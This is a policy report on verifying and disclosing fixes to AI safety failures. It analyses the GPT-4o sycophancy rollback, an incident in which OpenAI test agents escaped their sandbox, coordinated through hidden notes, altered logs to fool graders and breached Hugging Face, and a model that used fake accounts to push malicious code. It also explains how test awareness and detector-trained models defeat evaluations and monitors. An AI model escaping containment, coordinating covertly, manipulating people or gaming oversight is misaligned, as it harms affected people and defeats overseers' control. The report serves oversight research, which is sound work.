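# Requiring AI companies to prove and disclose that safety failures are fixed: costs, trade-offs and targeted government intervention

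## How a safety failure in an AI model is found, fixed, checked and reported

Companies that build advanced AI models sometimes discover after release that a model behaves dangerously or that users can get around its safety measures. The company usually announces a fix, but outsiders can seldom tell whether it works because they cannot inspect the model or see the tests behind the announcement. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some of the companies themselves have proposed requiring developers to show what failed, what they did in response and how they know the response worked. The proposals range from requiring developers to file a report to letting a government keep a model out of use until its developer has repaired it, and their costs vary just as widely.

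In this report, remediation means correcting a safety failure and its cause. It consists of corrective actions, such as retraining the model, adding a filter or closing a network path. Verification means having someone other than the people responsible for the fix check that it was carried out and that it works. Disclosure means telling a regulator, the people affected or the public what failed and what the company did about it.

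### Frontier models and where their safeguards sit

Most of the proposals apply only to frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can be used in many different applications, and frontier models as the most capable of them. A law needs a more precise definition. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training.

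A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of data, then adjusts it in a stage called post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this stage for GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Engineers show the base model many examples of ideal answers, written by people or by other models. They then have it answer prompts, score each answer on reward signals such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals shape how the finished model behaves. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Developers also repeat post-training. OpenAI issued five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, all under the same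 name, so a fix confirmed in one version may not hold in the next.

Before each release, OpenAI tested the candidate model in several ways. Automated evaluations measured skills such as mathematics and coding. Staff experts talked with the model at length and judged how it felt to use. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. For frontier models, OpenAI added red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company attack the model to find its weaknesses. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such testing has since become harder to do reliably, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

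Safeguards sit in three places. Some are in the model itself, which the developer trains to decline dangerous requests. Others operate around the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful, and mentions that the company also analyses past usage for patterns of misuse. The rest are in the company's own computer systems, such as the isolated environments in which it tests models and the controls that protect a model's weights (the trained model's numerical parameters) against theft. A safeguard's location affects how well an outsider can check it. Someone with ordinary access can try to provoke a bad answer, but may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a classifier, and cannot see the company's network settings.

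### One failure, from discovery to follow-up

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) summarises complaints about the update, including that the model supported delusions.

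OpenAI took a weekend to find the failure, although some expert testers had told it before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, the results of its other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version, so it went ahead with the launch. It watched early usage and feedback over the two days after the rollout, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

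OpenAI began correcting the problem before it had fully diagnosed it. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it started a rollback, replacing the update with the previous version. This took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

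OpenAI changed its diagnosis within days. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its short notice of 29 April, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May it said the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, though it called this an early assessment. An engineer working from the first account would turn down one signal, whereas the second implies that the company must also test harmless-looking changes in combination.

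OpenAI mentioned no outside examiner in either post, and the public had only the company's word that the old version was back. That claim was fairly easy to believe, because a rollback is among the easiest fixes to confirm. The restored version already exists, so an examiner with access needs only to compare the model the company is now running with the one it ran before. The old version also has a record of real use. Users can repeat the sort of question that drew absurd praise and see how the model now responds. A rollback also doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis, because it removes every change in the update at once. A retrained model or a new filter has no earlier version to match and no record of use, and it relies on its makers' theory of what went wrong.

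Even a rollback is a limited fix. A company can use one only when the failure appeared with a recent change, and it loses whatever the update improved. For the GPT-4o update, the intended improvements included better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced but did not describe it as free of sycophancy, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The rollback also did not change the training and review process that had let the failure through.

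OpenAI reported the episode publicly in two instalments. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the first as "relatively thin", but in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) he welcomed the second and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

As follow-up, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, treat behavioural problems such as deception as grounds for blocking a launch, give more weight to testers' impressions and announce even subtle updates. Most of these promises addressed the cause of the failure. They were also the part of the remediation that outsiders were least able to confirm, because they mostly concern internal procedure and OpenAI named nobody outside the company to check on them later.

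### How the demand for proof arose

The demand for proof that safety failures are fixed grew out of voluntary promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a set of commitments to the White House. These included testing by independent experts before release and a way for third parties to report vulnerabilities, so that flaws could be "found and fixed quickly", according to the fact sheet reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The fact sheet did not provide for anyone to confirm the fixes. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank called the commitments a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation. California's legislature passed binding rules in Senate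 Bill 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In the same month he commissioned the study that became the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and in 2025 the state enacted a narrower transparency law, SB 53. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 model for almost three weeks after a government order, and in July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

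SB 1047 went well beyond transparency. The bill, archived by AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, along with expensive modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited any release that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm and, from 2026, required a yearly outside audit. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney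 General, but the reporting clause did not require them to describe or prove a repair.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to what the bill covered. He argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, giving the public a false sense of security. He also argued that it would burden even basic uses of a large system, whether or not the setting was risky. He accepted that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not specifically object to the audits or the incident reports.

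### What the terms leave out

Most of SB 1047's duties concerned preventing safety failures. Remediation begins after a failure has been found, when there is usually a known way to reproduce it. A check on a fix can therefore be narrower than a general safety test, though the examiner still has to try variations on the original failure and look for new faults the fix may have caused. Prevention and remediation overlap when the fix is a new version of the model, because the developer is then releasing a model as well as repairing one.

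Verification differs from a compliance audit, and the FRONTIER Act provides for both. Under section 4, an auditor reports each year on whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own safety framework, meaning its written rules for measuring and limiting catastrophic risk. Under section 5, the very largest developers must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a government-licensed outside body that judges whether the developer's measures against detected risks are adequate and recommends corrective actions where they are not. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI had run its automated tests, expert reviews and A/B test. An auditor might well have found that staff had followed the company's procedure, even though that procedure included no test for sycophancy.

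Disclosure also has two audiences, the government and the public. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would file incident reports confidentially with a Commerce Department official, who would give Congress and the President only anonymised, aggregated information about them once a year. These incident reports are separate from the reports that developers must publish when they release a model. A regulator could therefore learn of a serious failure without the model's users finding out. One argument for confidentiality is that a full public account of how someone defeated a safeguard may help others do the same.

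### Five degrees of requirement

Existing practices and proposed laws fall into five levels, based on how much a company must do beyond saying it has fixed the problem.

1. The company reports its fix. OpenAI's two posts on GPT-4o are of this kind, although OpenAI cited no legal duty to write them. Readers depend on the company for both the facts and the choice of facts.

2. The law punishes false reports. The evidence still comes from the company, but a lie now carries a penalty. The FRONTIER Act forbids a developer to make knowingly inaccurate statements in the report it publishes with a new model, and exempts statements that it made reasonably and in good faith. A company that honestly believes in a fix that does not work would break no rule of this sort.

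3. An outsider gives an opinion. Someone who had no part in the fix examines it and states a conclusion, without the power to block anything. A company can invite such a person, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it engaged the research groups METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behaviour, or the law can require one, as with the IVOs.

4. Government retests. Officials run their own tests on the repaired system. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 in both their old and their new form in June 2026; Anthropic announced the favourable verdict itself.

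5. The model stays restricted until the fix passes. Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would work this way, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which one of the bill's sponsors published. Each order would set out the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to lift it once the developer met them or the danger had passed.

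The degrees are numbered by the burden they place on the company, and they need not occur in that order. A government can restrict a model before any outsider has given an opinion, and a company can volunteer for a government retest that no law requires. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o never went past the first degree, which was arguably enough because millions of users could see the effects of the rollback for themselves.

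## What counts as evidence that a fix works

A company that announces a fix may mean that the reported failure no longer occurs, that all similar failures have stopped, or that it has removed the cause. An examiner can check the reported failure by repeating the original conditions, but has to invent variations that nobody has reported yet to check for similar ones. A claim to have removed the cause also requires explaining why the system failed and testing that explanation.

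### One week of repairs in July 2026

OpenAI's Hugging Face incident shows how much these claims can differ. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of AI agents, models that work through long tasks using software tools. The agents ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. In late June, agents exploited a flaw in that service and gave themselves administrator rights. Their activity took the service down on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential the agents had used, blocked the vulnerable paths and limited the kinds of request agents could send.

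Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, and OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the public internet again through Artifactory. They then exploited a separate, previously unknown vulnerability in it, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

The repair blocked later attempts to obtain administrator rights, but it did not stop the wider class of failure, in which agents used a package service to get out of their environment. The agents also kept leaving each other notes, in text files on Artifactory before the rebuild and in folder names afterwards. OpenAI later traced part of the cause to training, which had rewarded models for probing their surroundings when the intended tools did not work. None of the repairs made on 5 and 6 July changed the models' training.

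The cause of a failure determines which fix is sufficient. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused and trying to speed up a program, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If the model meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs something stronger and more expensive.

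The post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a more innocent explanation. In one, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The models were confused about which of two instructions took priority, and the behaviour disappeared once the researchers made the priority clear. In another, removing a line from the prompt that told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation implied for its own goals cut the rate at which it blackmailed people from 86% to 18%. The line evidently explained much of the behaviour, though the remaining rate is still substantial. Many motives can produce the same action, so a diagnosis that fits the facts may still be wrong, and a fix based on it may fail when circumstances change.

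### Inspecting infrastructure and sampling behaviour

Examiners can inspect a repair to infrastructure directly. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its own cybersecurity tests had acted against real people. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes the institute made before resuming its riskiest tests: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. An outsider could check the first two by reading the network rules, trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment,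 and staging a forbidden action to see whether it triggers an alarm.

Inspection only covers paths that someone has thought of. An inspector who visited OpenAI on 7 July with a list of known flaws might well have approved the rebuilt service. OpenAI concluded that no single control should be trusted, and that each security goal needs several independent controls tested by repeated automated attacks.

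A fix to a model's behaviour leaves much less to inspect. Retraining changes a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell from them whether the model will now respect a boundary. An examiner can sample the model's behaviour in many situations or study its internal activity while it runs. AISI therefore treated its incident as two problems. It secured the test environment on the assumption that a model might misbehave, and separately investigated why Mythos 5 had done so.

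A model's failure rate depends on the instructions and software it runs with, so a company that reports a rate has to name the setting in which it was measured. After its incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure it should not touch. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. The incident, however, took place in a research environment without those protections.

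### How much a clean run of tests shows

Suppose an examiner runs *n* independent tests of a repaired model and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very nearly −3. After 1,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.3%. A model with that failure rate would fail 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but these tests cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about three million clean tests. For very small samples, the exact formula is more accurate than the shortcut. Even by that formula, the three failed attempts to get out through OpenAI's rebuilt service were compatible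 with a success rate above 60%.

Small samples can still show that a fix had some effect. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs (about 21%). If Anthropic retrained the model and AISI then saw 43 clean runs, the improvement would almost certainly be real, because the old failure rate would produce that result only about once in 24,000 times. But the upper bound on the new rate would still be about 7%, which is far too high for a model that thousands of companies might use.

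A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests will still probably let at least one through in 100 independent attempts. The probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep it below 1%, the filter would have to stop about 99.99% of dangerous requests.

Both calculations assume that each test or attempt is independent, which is often untrue in practice. A thousand rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single test. Someone who sends a filter the same request a hundred times may get the same refusal every time, in which case 63% is too high. For an attacker who learns from each refusal, it is too low. Attackers also look for a "universal jailbreak", a way around a model's safety rules that works on many requests. The UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that the time AISI's testers needed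 to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, and that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way. Once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, the filter's average success rate on ordinary attempts no longer matters much.

Agents can also pass discoveries to one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found when they examined the OpenAI incident. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes took part, and within four hours agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole cybersecurity test. Counting those runs as 1,200 independent trials would have been badly misleading.

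The choice of tests matters as much as their number. The test OpenAI was running had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board were among those 198. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work. An examiner who checked a repair with short, solvable tasks could run thousands without ever seeing the behaviour.

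Finally, the examiner has to notice a failure when it happens. AISI tuned an automated cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and still treats its counts as lower bounds. If a detector catches only half of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean tests doubles to roughly 6/*n*. Failures can also lie outside the material searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained a fourth incident, while preparing material requested by METR, an outside group. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case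 of similar or worse severity.

### Models that recognise a test

These calculations all assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Test awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines that assumption, and there is now strong evidence that models have it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. In each company's family of closed models, the newest did best. The study did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

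If a model's answers don't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that the model hasn't recognized the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internals of six openly available models and found a signal in all of them that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this awareness, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test. These models were much smaller than the frontier models that regulators worry about. The paper also notes that an outside evaluator declined to give any assessment of one frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

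A model that recognises it is being tested may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it takes the situation for a game without consequences. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites experiments in which Gemini models recognised which forbidden action a test was meant to detect and took it on purpose. Tests can therefore make a fix look less effective than it is, although a company under pressure to prove a repair is more tempted to accept results that make the fix look more effective than it is.

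Training against misbehaviour can make it harder to tell whether a fix works. If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector catches it doing something forbidden, the model may stop doing it, or may stop only where the detector would catch it. Both changes lower the penalty, and the developer can't use the same detector to distinguish them afterwards. The retrained model then passes the test it was trained against, which is the one the company is most likely to offer as proof.

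OpenAI's investigation gives some reason to take this seriously. Some of its models tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders by erasing or altering their own output and logs, but the attempts OpenAI found did not change the logs that its graders and monitors saw. It found little sign that the models tried to deceive human reviewers. The tampering was a direct response to the way the graders assigned rewards. The models also described it openly in their written reasoning, and a developer who penalised such statements might well get models that omit them.

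The newest evidence on actual repairs is ambiguous. In follow-up work on the Mythos 5 incident, AISI and Anthropic both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of the test. Li and colleagues recount that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, said it was in a test rose from 20% to 80% during its training. If a model becomes better at recognising tests, better test results alone cannot show that its conduct has improved.

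Examiners have two partial remedies when a model may recognise that it is being tested. They can make tests more realistic, as AISI did in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) by comparing its test scenarios with records of its own staff's work with a coding agent. They can also strengthen or suppress the model's internal signal for test awareness. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which safety-relevant behaviour changed when researchers did this. If a repaired model stays well behaved with the signal suppressed, the case for the repair is much stronger. But this intervention requires access to the model's weights, so an examiner with ordinary access to the product cannot attempt it. Monitoring the model in use will not fully make up for weak tests either, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties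 that make monitoring possible are weakening.

### Why a check expires

A fix that passed an honest check may stop working later. Engineers call it a regression when a later change brings back an old fault or weakens a protection. OpenAI warns that security gaps often arise by accident, sometimes through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Model behaviour can regress too, because each new round of training can shift habits that nobody meant to change. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which combined harmless-looking changes, was close to an example of this.

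A check applies only to the version that the examiner tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how the company offers it to users. A material change would suspend or downgrade the certificate pending review. Information security and aviation already use variants of this principle. But AI companies update their products far more often, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

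When a company repairs a failure, it can partly avoid that difficulty by keeping the case that exposed the failure and rerunning it on every new version, whether or not the change seems important. But developers may train on a test that stays the same, deliberately or not, until passing it is little evidence that the repair works. An outside examiner therefore needs some tests that the company has never seen. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments where the company can neither watch nor influence the tests.

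### What an examiner needs to see

The access an examiner needs depends on what the company claims to have fixed. For a single reported instance of bad behaviour, the original prompt or transcript and ordinary access to the repaired system may be enough, though the examiner should also be able to turn off the surrounding filters and see the model's own answers. A claim about a class of failures requires much more testing, and the examiner needs access to both the old and new versions to measure how much the failure rate has fallen. For an infrastructure repair, the examiner needs network settings, logs and permission to attack the system, while access to the model matters little.

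Claims about what caused a failure need the most evidence. In July 2026 METR proposed outside investigations of serious incidents, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR asked for. Investigators would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough investigations, they would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. METR also wants investigators to determine whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the cause. It estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

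Some of this evidence disappears unless the company keeps it. Replaying an incident requires the full record of messages and a copy of the files as they stood at the time, and even that may not be enough if the model was using live websites. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers retain activity logs, system documentation and information about an agent's tools, and that they supply these to investigators on request.

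### Grades of proof

The strength of the evidence that a fix works can be graded by how little it depends on trusting the company. These grades are separate from the five degrees of requirement described earlier, which measure how much a rule demands.

| Grade of proof | Access the outsider has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company statement | None | The company chooses the facts, and may honestly misjudge its own repair |
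| Published results, with test methods and failure counts before and after the fix | None beyond what the company publishes | The company chooses the tests, and nobody else can rerun them |
| Outside review of internal documents | Reports, test records, perhaps interviews | Errors and gaps in the documents carry over into the review |
| Single outside test | Old and new versions, filters that can be switched off, the original failure | Rare failures slip through, the model may recognise the test, and the result soon goes out of date |
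| Repeated outside test | Continuing access, notice of changes, and a way to confirm which version the public is using | Nobody has agreed which changes should trigger a new test, and a determined company could still conceal things |

A company can reach the second grade on its own, and doing so is useful because readers cannot assess a bare statement that a failure is now rare. If the company instead reports "no failures in 1,000 attempts, against 210 before", readers can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate themselves and later hold the company to its claim.

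Document review is more independent than that, but it can still rest on little evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report using only that report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although the reviewers state that it made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. A review of this kind can expose bad reasoning, but it is unlikely to reveal that the company ran a test badly if the report describes the test well.

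The US government's retest of the filter on Fable 5 in June 2026 was a single outside test. Brundage and colleagues place short engagements roughly like this at the lowest of four levels of assurance. An examiner who has spent a few weeks with a system can report finding no evidence of a particular danger, but takes much of what the company says on trust. At the second level, examiners spend months on the work, rerun a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public is using. They also do limited continuous monitoring. Extensive monitoring over several years comes only at the third level. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that level might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and funders invested soon.

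Brundage and colleagues also observe that their two lower levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. That limit may be acceptable for most repairs, because the companies in the cases above mostly misjudged their own systems and later published the evidence. It becomes serious when a company needs a favourable result to put its most valuable product back on sale.

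## What companies must disclose about a fix, and what disclosure costs

Outsiders can weigh the evidence for a fix only if the company releases it. Four sets of rules now require developers of frontier models to report serious incidents: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and the European Union's AI Act with its Code of Practice. A report under the state laws can be very short and need not mention a fix. The EU rules call for an account of the company's response, but it is unclear which incidents they cover.

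### What an incident report must contain

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to a guide by METR, its stricter duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The developer may amend its report later but does not have to. SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to require a follow-up or a technical investigation, so a company can comply in full without mentioning a fix.

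The California Legislature exempted these reports from the state's public-records law, and the public sees only a yearly summary that combines all incidents. Cal OES and the state's Attorney General may share the reports with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other appropriate state agencies. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the two offices are not allowed to share them with other developers whose models might fail in the same way.

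SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that leaves the repair out of its report has made no statement about it that could be false. The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue threshold.

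New York gives developers less time to report and sets larger fines. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), developers there have 72 hours to report, under a "reasonable belief" standard, and repeat violations can bring a $3 million fine. New York's regulators can also write detailed rules, so they may be able to add a question about repairs without a new law. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Illinois defines a critical safety incident in the same words as the other two states, and existing reporting laws require little more than a date and a brief summary.

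The EU asks for more. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice, as OpenAI has, also report the cause of the incident and what they have done or intend to do about it. The first report of a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days, and a final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. This sequence suits repairs better than a single early report, because a company seldom knows in the first few days whether its fix has worked. OpenAI revised its explanation of the GPT-4o failure within a week.

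EU fines can also hurt a large company. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million.

The state reports are short partly because the laws have a different purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for future policy. Brief reports may be enough to show which kinds of incident are becoming more common, but readers can't use them to check whether a particular company has fixed a particular flaw.

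### Who disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and when

Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 incident before OpenAI knew its own models were responsible. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, in a campaign of more than 17,000 automated actions, as KQED reported. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI received an alert on 19 July that looked unrelated, and on 20 July its staff found evidence that their agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July. The agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

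OpenAI had seen earlier signs. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through the package service that they later used in July. An internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to agents using the package service as a message board and a route through the network. The staff advised that the test could continue. On 6 July, while repairing the service, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator rights.

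OpenAI's public announcement came 56 days after the first confirmed escape, but only one day after it learned of its part in the attack on Hugging Face. None of the legal deadlines would have made it announce sooner after learning this, because they start when a company discovers an incident or has reason to believe that one has occurred, and OpenAI met even New York's 72-hour deadline. Most of the delay came earlier, when staff did not recognise the warning signs as serious and no state law clearly required anyone to report them.

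California did not consider even the July attack reportable. Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Under SB 53, theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or injury. Catastrophic harm means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so the only remaining category was a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

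Arnold and Llerena thought that each part of this definition was open to argument and that the last was the hardest to meet. They wrote in July, before outsiders knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The August reports showed that some had, which strengthens the argument that there was deception. But a company still has to judge whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows whether it must report. Arnold and Llerena object that people usually need the information in a report to make that judgement.

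OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, though it could have argued that it had no duty to. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems, and the closest match in its list is serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical property. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but guidelines do not bind the courts. The Act also applies to models on the EU market, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage. LawAI argues that the whole incident probably still fell under the Act because it involved a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way.

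In May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded a public software registry for the Ruby programming language with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office. When the law is this uncertain, the company largely decides what to report. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-outs within days of OpenAI's announcement. None of these incidents triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

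### What OpenAI had repaired by August

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August that includes a four-part repair plan. Many of the sentences under the plan's repeated heading "Changes made" describe work that is still in progress or planned. The table sorts the main measures by OpenAI's wording and includes the emergency steps the company took in July.

| Part of the plan | Done | Under way | Promised or set as a goal |
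|---|---|---|---|
| Security and containment | Shut down the research model and locked away its weights; removed the package service from the test environment; required risky code to run in isolated virtual machines | Narrowing internet access across research systems; adding sensors; building tools to halt tests quickly | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own agents to find weaknesses |
| Monitoring | Extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training runs and tests of frontier models; set up round-the-clock alerts for the most severe cases | Building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers an alert | Monitoring wherever a model can use tools; notifying staff within 30 minutes |
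| Alignment, or training models to behave as intended | Created a test of how often models compromise systems they should not touch | Adding safety examples to training data; penalising unsafe behaviour in more training runs | Thresholds for stepping in when a model misbehaves during training |
| Incident response | Nothing clearly finished | Adding a procedure for misbehaving models to the existing response plan | Naming the teams that must respond and the people who may stop or restart work |

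The plan sets no completion dates, so outsiders will find it hard to show that OpenAI has fallen behind. Most of the finished work concerns infrastructure, which an inspector could check directly. The alignment work addresses the training that had rewarded models for probing their surroundings, and consists mostly of efforts to expand existing methods. OpenAI gave no figures showing that retraining had made any model less likely to probe its surroundings.

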